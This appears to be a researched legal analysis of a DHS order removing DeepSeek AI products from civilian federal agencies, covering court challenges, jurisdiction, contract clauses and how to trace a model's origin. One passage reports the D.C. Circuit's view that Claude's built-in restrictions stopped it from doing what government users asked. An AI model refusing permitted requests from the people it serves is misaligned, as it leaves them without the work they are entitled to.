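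A court might still accept a late petition. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *Harrow v. Department of Defense*, that a 60-day limit on appeals by federal employees was not an absolute bar, which left open the possibility of excusing late filings. A court could read FASCSA's limit the same way. But DeepSeek would need a good excuse, such as never having received the notification, and it would not have one if it received the notification in July and waited.

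Press coverage of the order mentions no petition by DeepSeek. One could have gone unnoticed, though a Chinese AI company suing the Department of Homeland Security would normally make headlines quickly. Chinese companies have sometimes challenged such measures and won. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge in Washington to suspend its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, largely because the evidence was thin. DeepSeek has less reason to sue than Xiaomi did, because Xiaomi stood to lose American investors and the order would lose DeepSeek very few customers.

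### The Anthropic ruling

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, began when the company refused to relax contract terms that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The department then excluded Claude from its supply chain. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

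Hegseth acted against Anthropic under two statutes, FASCSA and a defense procurement law, so the company had to sue in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims in the procurement law case. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company, and in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) she called the record behind the government's actions "slim". DeepSeek does not have a second case of this kind to bring, because Mullin acted only under FASCSA.

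The D.C. Circuit decided the FASCSA case the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way overseas. The court concluded that the department could not be sure the model would perform as needed.

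Much of the case concerned the definition of supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, not an American company that openly enforces its contract. The majority disagreed. According to CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, the judges took "manipulate" to mean simply to arrange or control with skill, and "deny" to mean to refuse. They focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She read the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who deliberately and deceptively subvert a product, and warned that under the majority's reading, any supplier able and willing to enforce restrictions the department thinks unreasonable becomes a risk.

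Frazier (2026) supports her reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faulting the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates points to a different kind of threat. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the court had not decided by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

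### What the ruling means for DeepSeek

Hegseth acted against Anthropic under section 4713, while Mullin acted against DeepSeek under section 1323. Section 4713 lets an agency head act alone, but only for his own agency. He must find in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must normally notify the supplier first, but can delay this in urgent national security cases. An order under section 1323 can bind the whole civilian government, but it needs the Council's recommendation. The section has no comparable exception for urgent cases, so DeepSeek had a stronger right to be heard beforehand than Anthropic did.

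This matters most for the claim of unfair procedure. Anthropic lost on due process because the department had promptly told it about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to respond. If the government gave DeepSeek no advance notice, it could not rely on that part of the ruling, because section 1323 promises a chance to respond before the exclusion. DeepSeek would do better to rely on the statute than on the Constitution, because the D.C. Circuit has held that foreign organizations with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim due process rights, and DeepSeek may well be one.

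Both powers use the same definition of supply chain risk, so the majority's reading applies here too. As long as that reading stands, DHS does not have to show that anybody in Hangzhou means harm. A rehearing probably would not help DeepSeek much, even if Henderson's reading prevailed. Her reading would also cover a foreign intelligence service secretly copying American officials' prompts from a company's servers, which is close to the typical case she had in mind. It would hurt only the weaker parts of DHS's case, because an accidental flaw in the iPhone app is not a deliberate act of subversion, and data collection that DeepSeek describes in its own privacy policy is hardly deceptive.

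The majority's deference would probably carry over as well. CCIA quotes the judges as giving the department "more deference" on questions that involve "assessments of national security", and DHS would claim the same treatment. But DHS would have a weaker claim to urgency, because its order concerns chatbot use at civilian agencies. According to Clearinghouse, when the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict and called Anthropic's possible losses "relatively contained". Anthropic had put those losses at hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. DeepSeek has far less federal business to lose, so it would still have little hope of getting the order suspended.

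The free speech part of the ruling has almost no bearing on DeepSeek. The judges found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation. There is no sign that DeepSeek was negotiating with DHS.

DeepSeek's best argument is that the order is too broad, because much of what DHS fears arises only on DeepSeek's own servers. A court could reasonably ask why the Council did not recommend banning only the hosted service. Anthropic could not make this argument so easily, because the Defense Department objected to restrictions built into Claude itself, which would have applied wherever the model ran. DHS would probably answer DeepSeek by citing the possibility of hidden malware and adding that any agency with a safe arrangement could ask for an exception. The strength of the malware argument would depend on how much evidence the government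 has.

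## Why military and intelligence systems are outside the order

The order binds civilian agencies but does not cover all of their computers. According to Bot Mutiny, it leaves out "their national security systems" and "secure compartmented information systems". FASCSA uses the word "sensitive" instead of "secure", but the systems are evidently the same. Mullin had to leave out both kinds of system because FASCSA gave him no power over them. In December 2025, Congress passed separate restrictions on DeepSeek for the military and the intelligence agencies.

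### Who can issue orders for which systems

Section 1323 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code divides the power to issue these orders among three officials. The Secretary of Defense can issue them for the Defense Department and for national security systems anywhere in the government, except systems that handle sensitive compartmented information. The Director of National Intelligence can issue them for those systems and for the intelligence community, meaning the CIA and the other agencies and offices that gather and analyze intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue them for civilian agencies, but only "to the extent not covered" by the other two officials' powers.

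Some agencies belong to two of these groups. The National Security Agency, for example, is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Congress dealt with this by letting the Director act only where the Defense Secretary's power does not apply, so the Defense Secretary has authority over an ordinary office computer at the NSA.

Section 1323 gives no reason for the division, but secrecy is a likely one. DHS could hardly check what software runs on networks that most of its staff are not cleared to see. The division also predates FASCSA, since DHS's 2017 directive against Kaspersky excluded national security systems.

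If the three officials' orders together exclude a supplier from the whole government, GSA and the other agencies that run shared contracts must remove its products from those contracts. Mullin's order alone does not trigger that duty. This probably makes little difference for DeepSeek, because GSA is a civilian agency and the order already binds it.

### What counts as a national security system

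The definition comes from section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a June revision of the department's purchasing rules, repeats it almost word for word. An information system qualifies if an agency uses or operates it, or someone else does so on the agency's behalf, and its function, operation or use meets any of these tests:

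- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security.
- It involves the command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies if it is protected at all times by the procedures for classified defense or foreign policy information.

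The "critical" test excludes routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel. This exclusion applies only to that test, so a payroll database that was classified because it listed undercover officers would still be a national security system.

A sensitive compartmented information system is a national security system authorized to hold that kind of intelligence. None of these tests depends on which agency owns the system, so Mullin's order can cover some of a department's systems and not others.

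### Some hard cases

A diplomat at the State Department may have two computers. The order covers the unclassified one, because State is a civilian agency. It doesn't cover the other, which is on a classified network and is therefore a national security system. Only the Defense Secretary could issue a FASCSA order for that computer, even though it belongs to State. If it handled sensitive compartmented information, the Director of National Intelligence would have that authority instead.

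The order covers an ordinary payroll system at the Agriculture Department because the system is unclassified and routine. The same software at the Pentagon is not a national security system either, but the order does not cover it because the Defense Department owns it.

The FBI is part of the Justice Department, and Mullin's order covers an agent investigating bank fraud on an unclassified desktop. Section 6305 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists only the bureau's Directorate of Intelligence among the elements of the intelligence community. But a database for tracking foreign spies would be outside the order whichever part of the bureau ran it, because it involves intelligence activities.

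The intelligence offices inside civilian departments are the hardest case. Treasury and DHS both have one, and the DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis is also on the section 6305 list. Their classified systems are clearly outside the order. But an unclassified laptop that a DHS intelligence analyst uses to book travel is not a national security system, so going by the order's stated exclusions, the order covers it. Under FASCSA, however, the Director of National Intelligence issues orders for the intelligence community, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has authority only over what remains. On a strict reading, Mullin could not use FASCSA to bind the intelligence office in his own department.

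He could still ban DeepSeek there by ordinary instruction, as any department head can. Where such an office shares its department's unclassified network, the technicians who remove DeepSeek from the rest of the network would probably remove it from the analyst's laptop too.

### The December 2025 restrictions

The order's exclusion of military and intelligence systems does not leave soldiers and spies free to use DeepSeek. News coverage may have given that impression because it said little about the rules for the military. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch described the December 2025 law as targeting DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The law also contains a broader ban for the Defense Department.

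President Trump signed the defense act on December 18, 2025. Section 1532 (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in AGORA's database of AI laws) gave the Defense Secretary 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require "the exclusion and removal of covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The section also barred contractors, from the same date, from using such AI in their work on the department's contracts.

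"Covered artificial intelligence" means any AI developed by DeepSeek, and any successor to it. It also includes AI from High-Flyer and from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. This wording avoids both weaknesses of the Senate bill because it plainly covers downloaded weights and does not depend on the size of High-Flyer's stake in DeepSeek.

The Defense Secretary can waive the ban case by case, but only where he finds it necessary for one of four purposes:

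- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities
- mission-critical functions

He must also take steps to limit the risk. A military laboratory that wants to look for flaws in V4.1-Flash would have a good case for a waiver, much as a civilian laboratory would with CISA.

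Section 1532 makes a ban mandatory only for AI from DeepSeek and from High-Flyer and its affiliates. For other companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the Defense Secretary had only to "consider" guidance against AI that he finds a risk to national security. If he issues none, section 1532 does not stop the Pentagon from using another Chinese company's model. Some summaries make the ban sound wider. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, counts AI from any company based in those four countries as "covered". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532 as prohibiting systems from those countries.

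Section 6604 covers the intelligence community and is much narrower. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* has the full text. Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write standards requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the community's national security systems, including those that contractors run for it. The first version was due within 60 days, by February 16, 2026. The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research, with rules for limiting the risk when an agency uses an exception.

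Like the Senate bill, section 6604 does not ban purchases and may not cover downloaded weights. This is odd because intelligence agencies hold some of the government's most sensitive data but have its weakest rules on DeepSeek. Their classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so an analyst could not open DeepSeek's app there. DeepSeek could realistically get onto those networks only if someone installed the weights, which is where the section's coverage is weakest.

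In section 6603 of the act, Congress also required the Director to apply the community's AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. It also called for testing standards that cover safety and trustworthiness. A DeepSeek model on a classified server would come under those policies even if it is not an "application", but they would not necessarily keep it out.

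### How far officials have carried them out

Neither the Defense Secretary's instruction under section 1532 nor the Director's standards under section 6604 appear to be public.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules offer some evidence on the defense side. The June 29 revision came more than five months after the section 1532 deadline and included a new part on prohibited sources. Its cover memo lists the laws the revision carries out, including two earlier bans concerning Chinese military companies and their lobbyists, but not section 1532. Officials were still working on these rules in July, when the Pentagon revised them again to tell contracting officers not to treat the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a Chinese military company.

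The Defense Secretary may still have followed the law by sending an internal memo. The department had been blocking DeepSeek on its networks since January 2025, so there was probably little left to remove. The statutory ban on contractors applies without any instruction from him. But the June revision gave contracting officers no DeepSeek clause to put in their contracts, so a small supplier could break the ban without knowing it exists.

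Even less is known about the intelligence side. The Director's office could have circulated its standards on a classified network, as it did with the details of its Acronis order. Congress did not require the office to publish them, so the office's silence is weak evidence that it missed the February deadline.

### No matching order so far

Neither the Defense Secretary nor the Director of National Intelligence appears to have issued a FASCSA order against DeepSeek. Both may have considered one, because the Council's rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require them and the Homeland Security Secretary to review the Council's recommendations and decide whether to act on them. However, the Council can limit a recommendation to some agencies, and it has not published its recommendation on DeepSeek, which may have concerned only civilian agencies.

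A matching order could also exist without the public knowing. The three known orders took 69 to 91 days to become public, so one signed since early September could still be unpublished in December.

The December 2025 law made further orders less urgent, but they would still be useful. An order from the Director could ban purchases, cover downloaded weights and settle the question of the analyst's laptop. One from the Defense Secretary could close a gap at civilian departments, where no published ban seems to cover classified networks outside the intelligence offices. The diplomat's second computer, for example, is a national security system, so Mullin's order does not apply. It does not belong to the Defense Department, so section 1532 does not apply either, and section 6604 covers only systems run by or for the intelligence community.

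The danger is probably small, since security officials have to approve software before anyone installs it on a military or intelligence network. But no rule names DeepSeek, so they would be relying on their own judgment.

### Who is covered and who is not

The table shows where matters stood in early December 2026, judging by what the government has made public.

| System or user | Who can issue a FASCSA order | Federal restriction on DeepSeek |
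|---|---|---|
| Ordinary systems at civilian agencies | Secretary of Homeland Security | The July 24 order |
| Defense Department systems and devices | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence for sensitive compartmented information | Section 1532 |
| National security systems of the intelligence community outside the Defense Department | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence for sensitive compartmented information | Section 6604, through the Director's standards |
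| Ordinary systems of intelligence offices in civilian departments | Director of National Intelligence, on a strict reading | Unclear |
| Other classified networks at civilian departments | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence for sensitive compartmented information | None published |
| Congress, federal courts and state governments | Nobody | None under these laws |
| Companies and private users | Nobody | None, apart from duties under federal contracts |

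Congress, the courts and the states make their own rules about DeepSeek. For example, a judge's clerk who pasted a draft opinion into DeepSeek's app would not violate Mullin's order or the December law.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not affect private use. This includes most federal employees' off-duty use. A Treasury official can have the DeepSeek app on her own phone because the order covers what agencies buy and what runs on their systems. Sailors have less freedom because the Navy's January 2025 memo also ruled out personal use.

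Government information can therefore still reach DeepSeek's servers through the Treasury official's phone. If she typed part of a confidential memo into the app at home, she might break other rules on handling official information, but the order would not have prevented it. Removing DeepSeek from every civilian system would not change that, and might make her slightly more likely to use the app this way if she had been used to having the model at work.

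## Which products the order reaches

The DHS order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products, and third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations." Whether an agency must remove the search tool from Ohio depends on the quoted phrase. Published accounts of the order don't include a definition, and the phrase has no settled meaning in purchasing law or computing.

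Journalists have paraphrased the notice's wording on third-party products in different ways. Yonhap dropped the word "developed" and wrote of third-party products using DeepSeek implementations, which sounds like products that run a DeepSeek model. Bot Mutiny at one point wrote "built on", which could also describe a new model made by retraining DeepSeek's. EconoTimes wrote of "some third-party services built with its technology", which could include a program that a DeepSeek chatbot only helped to write.

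### Third-party products and the purchase ban

EconoTimes has given conflicting reports on whether the purchase ban covers third-party products. Its article from late on October 21 appeared to apply both the ban and the removal requirement to them, but the article it published about five hours later applied only the removal requirement, as Bot Mutiny does. The two commands probably do differ in scope, though the apparent difference may just be loose drafting.

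The purchase ban covers a tool that runs a DeepSeek model even without the third-party phrase. The model is DeepSeek's product whoever delivers it, and the Council's rules treat a supplier "at any tier" as a source. An agency that bought such a tool would therefore be acquiring a DeepSeek product along with the vendor's own software. The vendor might reply that DeepSeek supplied nothing because the vendor only downloaded free files, but this argument is weak because a company can be a source under the rules without being paid.

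The gap between the purchase ban and the removal duty is wider for products less closely tied to DeepSeek. Suppose another American company retrains V4.1-Flash on court opinions and sells the result under its own name. That company can fairly call the new model its own product, so a ban on buying DeepSeek's products might not apply, although the removal duty might. An agency could then buy the model lawfully and have to remove it on arrival.

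The first Acronis order suggests that DHS added the third-party phrase on purpose. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) says that order covers everything "produced or provided by" Acronis and its affiliates, and mentions no separate category for other companies' products built with Acronis software. DHS went further with DeepSeek, presumably to cover products that the words "DeepSeek products" would miss.

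### Affiliates

Accounts of the order do not list DeepSeek's affiliates. Federal purchasing rules generally treat two businesses as affiliates if one controls or could control the other, or if a third party controls or could control both. The businesses need not own shares in each other.

High-Flyer meets this test because Liang controls both the hedge fund and DeepSeek. Agencies would have to bar any software High-Flyer offered, though a fund that trades Chinese shares has little to sell them. The test would also cover a new company that Liang set up to release the next model, so DeepSeek could not avoid the order by changing its name or moving its staff.

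China Mobile and China Telecom are probably not affiliates. They invested in DeepSeek in October, but through a partnership that one of Liang's companies manages, and no reported term of the deal gives them control. Nor is a company such as Nvidia an affiliate, since it hosts a DeepSeek model under a licence open to anybody. A service from any of these companies could still fall under the order as a third-party product if it ran a DeepSeek model.

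### Three readings of the phrase

On a narrow reading, "developed using DeepSeek implementations" means the product runs a model DeepSeek released. Engineers often call a working installation of a system an implementation. LexBlog describes a government contract clause on AI that seems to use the word this way, since it covers customizations to "AI Systems or associated implementations or workflows".

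The narrow reading is easy to apply because a vendor can normally look up which model its product calls. But a company could easily evade it by training V4.1-Flash for one more afternoon and renaming it. The company could then truthfully say that its product no longer runs a model DeepSeek released.

A middle reading closes that loophole by covering any model derived from DeepSeek's weights, usually by further training (fine-tuning), compressing the weights to fit on smaller machines, or merging them with another model's. Under this reading, "developed" has its ordinary sense, since the company that retrained V4.1-Flash on court opinions developed a product using DeepSeek's model. The reading also fits DHS's concern about flaws in the models themselves, because light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little and any flaw could survive it.

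It can be unclear whether a model counts as derived from DeepSeek's. A developer might copy a few layers from a DeepSeek model into a larger one, or merge it with four others. But whether DeepSeek's weights went into the new model is a matter of fact, and the people who built it know the answer.

On a broad reading, the phrase covers any product that somebody used DeepSeek to make. The wording allows this, because a programmer can develop a payroll system using DeepSeek without leaving a model in it. If DHS wanted to end all federal dependence on the company, this reading would achieve that.

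If DHS had meant to cover software written with DeepSeek's help, it could have written "developed using DeepSeek" and left out "implementations", which is redundant on that broad reading. Most of the risks it listed concern servers, accounts, prompts and models, and a finished payroll system built that way contains none of these. FASCSA also requires the Council to positively identify what agencies must remove. That is hard for products that contain a DeepSeek model and close to impossible for products that contain no trace of one, because an agency would have to ask every software supplier whether any of its programmers had used DeepSeek.

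The middle reading is the most convincing. It gives both "developed" and "implementations" a purpose, covers the products most likely to worry DHS, and allows an honest vendor to comply. The broad reading is the least likely to survive in court, but a nervous contracting officer could still adopt it, since the officer risks little by asking a supplier an unnecessary question.

### Where the readings agree

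The order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's own app, however they interpret the third-party phrase, because the app is the company's product.

The same is true when another company builds DeepSeek's programming interface into a product sold under its own brand. For example, a note-taking service might send each meeting transcript to DeepSeek and show the summary under its own logo. An agency that uses the service is using DeepSeek's hosted service through a middleman, and its transcripts end up on servers in China. DHS considers this the most worrying third-party case because the official who uploads the transcript has no reason to suspect that it goes to DeepSeek.

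An agency that runs downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own machines must also remove them, because the weights are a DeepSeek product. This applies even if nobody bought anything and the server has no internet connection.

American companies that host unaltered DeepSeek weights are in the same position. The search company Perplexity began offering R1 from servers outside China in January 2025. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud catalogues that month, alongside models from many other makers. An agency that rents computing power from either company might worry that the whole cloud service now counts as a third-party product "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That result would be absurd, and the sensible course is to switch off only the DeepSeek models in the agency's account.

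### Where they differ

In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 topics the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek never released R1 1776, so an agency could keep it on a strict narrow reading. On the middle reading the agency would have to remove it, because Perplexity started from DeepSeek's weights. Perplexity changed the model's political answers but did not set out to look for hidden flaws.

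Models trained on DeepSeek's outputs raise a different problem. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate thousands of worked answers written by a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek did this itself in January 2025, training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Each of the six started out as either Llama, from the American company Meta, or Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek made and released these six models, so they are its own products and agencies must remove them however the order is read.

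A model that another company trains on DeepSeek's answers contains none of DeepSeek's weights, so only the broad reading would include it. Nvidia, for example, trained its 2025 Llama Nemotron reasoning models partly on answers from R1. The broad reading would require civilian agencies to remove these models because of some of the text in their training data, even though an American company built them on another American company's model. It would also reach almost any model trained on recent web pages, because people have posted DeepSeek's answers across the web since early 2025 and such models have learned a little from them.

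DHS would also find it awkward to argue that training on a model's outputs creates a lasting tie to that model. In a September advisory, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, which on this view would make DeepSeek's models partly American.

DeepSeek's open-source code is the hardest case. In February 2025 the company published several of the programs it uses to run and train its models efficiently. One of them, DeepEP, moves data between graphics chips, and vLLM can use it for large models unrelated to DeepSeek. An agency might therefore have DeepSeek's code on a server that runs only American models.

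No DeepSeek model is present there, so neither the narrow nor the middle reading of the third-party phrase applies. But the code itself is arguably a DeepSeek product, and FASCSA lets the government order the removal of software. Programmers also use "implementation" for code that carries out a published method, which fairly describes DeepEP. The risks DHS listed hardly fit a library whose code anyone can read, and DHS probably did not have it in mind. Where the library is optional, a cautious administrator could leave it out.

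Software written with DeepSeek's help falls under the order only on the broad reading. An agency's copy of such software contains no DeepSeek model and sends nothing to DeepSeek. The Council's rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also do not require private companies to remove anything from their own systems, except where an order applies to federal contractors. If a programmer uses DeepSeek while carrying out a federal contract, that use falls under the contractor's own duties.

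The table shows whether an agency would have to remove each product under each reading. The last column shows whether the purchase ban would also apply, assuming the ban names only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products.

| Product | Narrow: runs a model DeepSeek released | Middle: also models derived from its weights | Broad: DeepSeek used anywhere in making it | Purchase ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
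| DeepSeek's app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's programming interface behind another brand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaltered weights on a US company's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Altered weights on a US company's servers, such as R1 1776 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Weights on an agency's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if downloaded free |
| Llama or Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, if bought |
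| Llama or Qwen model that another company trained on DeepSeek's outputs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Software containing DeepSeek's open-source code | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Software whose programmers used DeepSeek as an assistant | No | No | Yes | No |

### Why a model's origin is hard to trace

Udinmwen's article calls third-party implementations "a major tracking challenge", and they would be hard to track even if DHS had defined the term perfectly. Anyone can copy a model's weights and rename the files. The MIT licence requires people who pass on copies to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice, but a company that runs the model on its own servers passes on no copies, so its customers may never see that notice.

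The easiest check is to compare hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If a file on an agency's server has the same hash as one that DeepSeek published, it is the same file, even if it has been renamed. But changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so this test finds only exact copies. Administrators routinely compress a model's weights to run it on a smaller machine, and the compressed file's hash won't match the original's.

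A model's settings file can also make it look like a DeepSeek model when it isn't. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with a settings file that names DeepSeek's V3 architecture, the design for how the model's parts fit together. A scanner that searched for the word "DeepSeek" would flag Kimi K2, even though Moonshot borrowed the design and trained its own weights.

Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers. A vendor can also instruct a model to give a different name.

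Specialists who have the weights of two models can often tell that they are related by comparing them layer by layer, because fine-tuning tends to leave a model statistically close to the one it came from. Heavy retraining or deliberate disguise makes this harder. The bigger obstacle is that a vendor selling a hosted service does not hand over its weights, so the agency can see only the inputs and outputs.

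A tester can sometimes guess which family a vendor's model belongs to by sending it odd strings of characters and seeing how many tokens the vendor charges for. Tokens are the fragments that models split text into. Each family has its own list of them, and a derived model usually keeps its parent's list. Such a guess would justify questioning the vendor but would hardly be enough to cancel a contract.

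An agency's network logs also do not record connections that a vendor makes from its own servers. If the note-taking service forwards transcripts to DeepSeek, the agency's logs contain only connections to the note-taking service, and the connection to China appears in the vendor's logs.

Customers can learn by accident that a product is built on a Chinese model. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, released a model called Composer 2 without saying which model it was based on. A user noticed an identifier in the software's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor then confirmed it. Cursor's conduct was normal for the industry, where companies often fine-tune an open-weight model and sell it under their own brand.

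### What inventories and supplier statements can show

An agency's best source is therefore the vendor. A salesperson who has never heard of R1 1776 may answer "no" to "Do you use DeepSeek?", so an agency will learn more by asking which models the product calls, who hosts them, and which published model each one started from. A vendor that did the training itself can answer all of this. One that rents its model from another company can only repeat what that company says, and the agency may have to ask that company directly.

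Software inventories help a little. Many suppliers already produce a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. It would probably show DeepEP but may well omit a model that the program reaches over the internet, because that model is not a component of the program. Newer versions of the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models and their training data, but these help only if the supplier fills them in truthfully.

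Federal agencies also compile yearly inventories of how they use AI. These are a sensible place to start looking, but an entry can name a vendor's product without naming the model it uses.

Any such record also goes out of date. The Ohio vendor could have signed an accurate statement in June that its tool used an American model, then switched to V4-Flash in August to save money. A useful statement would require the vendor to tell the agency before changing models. Vendors may resist this, since many route each request to whichever model is cheapest at the time.

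What a supplier can honestly promise depends on which reading applies. A vendor can state with confidence that its product runs no DeepSeek model, and usually that none of its models started from DeepSeek's weights. No large software company could truthfully swear that none of its programmers, and no contributor to the thousands of free libraries it relies on, ever asked DeepSeek for help. A contracting officer who demands that promise will get it mainly from companies that have not considered whether it is true.

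### Official guidance

GSA gave agencies a new way to set terms for AI 18 days before DHS's notice went on public inspection. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the policy on October 1 as a deviation, a change to purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The policy incorporated some public comments and was available for new contracts immediately. It is not guidance on the DHS order, so a contracting officer cannot rely on it to explain what "DeepSeek implementations" means.

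An explanation from DHS or CISA would carry much more weight than anyone else's reading of the four words. CISA is particularly well placed to give one because it has to decide whether the order covers a product before it can say whether an agency needs an exception. Rulings on R1 1776 and on an American model trained on R1's answers would be enough to show which of the three readings the government intends.

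## What federal contractors must do

Mullin addressed the order to agencies, so a company does not break it by running a DeepSeek model. A company's duties come from a standard clause in its federal contracts, in which it agrees to follow orders issued under FASCSA.

Agencies and contractors therefore have separate duties, which can begin on different dates. Agencies had to start removing DeepSeek in July, but their contractors may have had no duty to act until October, and may still be free to supply a product that the agency is not allowed to keep.

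### Which clause a contract contains

The Defense Department, GSA and NASA jointly write the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. In October 2023 they added clause 52.204-30, which deals with FASCSA orders. Their notice in the Federal Register (2023) applied the clause to solicitations (invitations to bid) issued on or after December 4, 2023. Contracting officers had six months from that date to add it to most existing indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency places orders over several years. An ordinary contract from before December 2023 may not include the clause, in which case the contractor has not agreed to any restriction on DeepSeek, though the agency must still remove it.

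Agencies are now replacing the clause as part of a general rewrite of the regulation. The new Part 40 gathers the government's supply chain bans, and its clause 52.240-91 replaces 52.204-30 and six other clauses, including those on Kaspersky, TikTok and Chinese telecommunications equipment. Each agency adopts the new clause through its own memo. The Treasury did so on November 3, 2025 (Monico, 2025, *Class Deviation No. 2025-00021*), and the Office of Personnel Management did so on May 20, 2026 (Manning, 2026, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40*). Two civilian agencies that invited bids in January 2026 could therefore have used different clauses.

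Both memos tell staff to leave the old clauses out of new contracts, but let the contracting officer decide whether to "enforce or amend" them in contracts already awarded. A contract from 2024 or early 2025 will therefore usually still contain 52.204-30. A supplier should not count on leniency, because both memos list FASCSA among the laws that the rewrite keeps.

They also describe the requirements for carrying out FASCSA orders as "streamlined" but list no reporting deadlines. A company with the newer clause has to take its deadlines from its own contract, because the old ones may no longer apply.

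### The ban and when it starts

Under clause 52.204-30, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), a contractor may not "provide or use as part of the performance of the contract" anything that an applicable order prohibits. The vendor in Ohio provides a DeepSeek model when it sells its search tool to a civilian agency. A consultant uses one when it has V4.1-Flash summarize public comments for the Environmental Protection Agency, even if it delivers only a Word document.

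DHS orders cover contracts that civilian agencies award, and Defense Department orders cover defense contracts. If the Ohio vendor also sold its tool to the Navy, Mullin's order would not affect that contract, but section 1532 of the December 2025 defense act would.

If DHS issues an order after the date of a solicitation, the ban applies to the contractor only once the contracting officer adds the order by amending the solicitation or modifying the contract. Even before then, the contractor must watch for new orders and report what it finds, so it may have to report a product that it is still allowed to supply.

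This gap is probably short in practice. The standard terms for commercial software require both sides to agree to a change, so a supplier could refuse the modification. The agency could then end the contract for its own convenience. PilieroMazza notes that these orders also stop agencies from extending or renewing contracts for prohibited items, so a supplier hoping for another year from January would have to replace its DeepSeek model by then anyway.

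Contractors on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule and other contracts shared by many agencies must also promptly remove a prohibited product from the contract when the contracting officer notifies them. A companion clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, 52.204-28, limits this duty to government-wide orders, and Mullin's order is not government-wide. The removal paragraph in 52.204-30 has no such limit. GSA acted against Acronis without waiting for a government-wide order, so Schedule vendors with DeepSeek models should expect GSA to contact them.

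### Checks, inquiries and subcontractors

To learn of new orders, contractors must search SAM.gov for the phrase "FASCSA order" at least once every three months, or as often as the contracting officer advises.

If a contractor identifies a new order that could affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has provided or used anything the order prohibits. The clause defines this as an inquiry designed to uncover information already "in the entity's possession" and does not require an internal or outside audit. For an AI product, that probably means reading the configuration files, invoices and hosting agreements, and asking the engineers which model it uses. The contractor would not have to hire specialists to compare its model's weights with DeepSeek's.

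This standard is quite easy to meet, and it can miss products built on a model rented from another company. If the host has never told the vendor which model its service uses, the vendor can search its own records in good faith and find nothing. A sensible vendor would ask the host, but the definition does not clearly require this.

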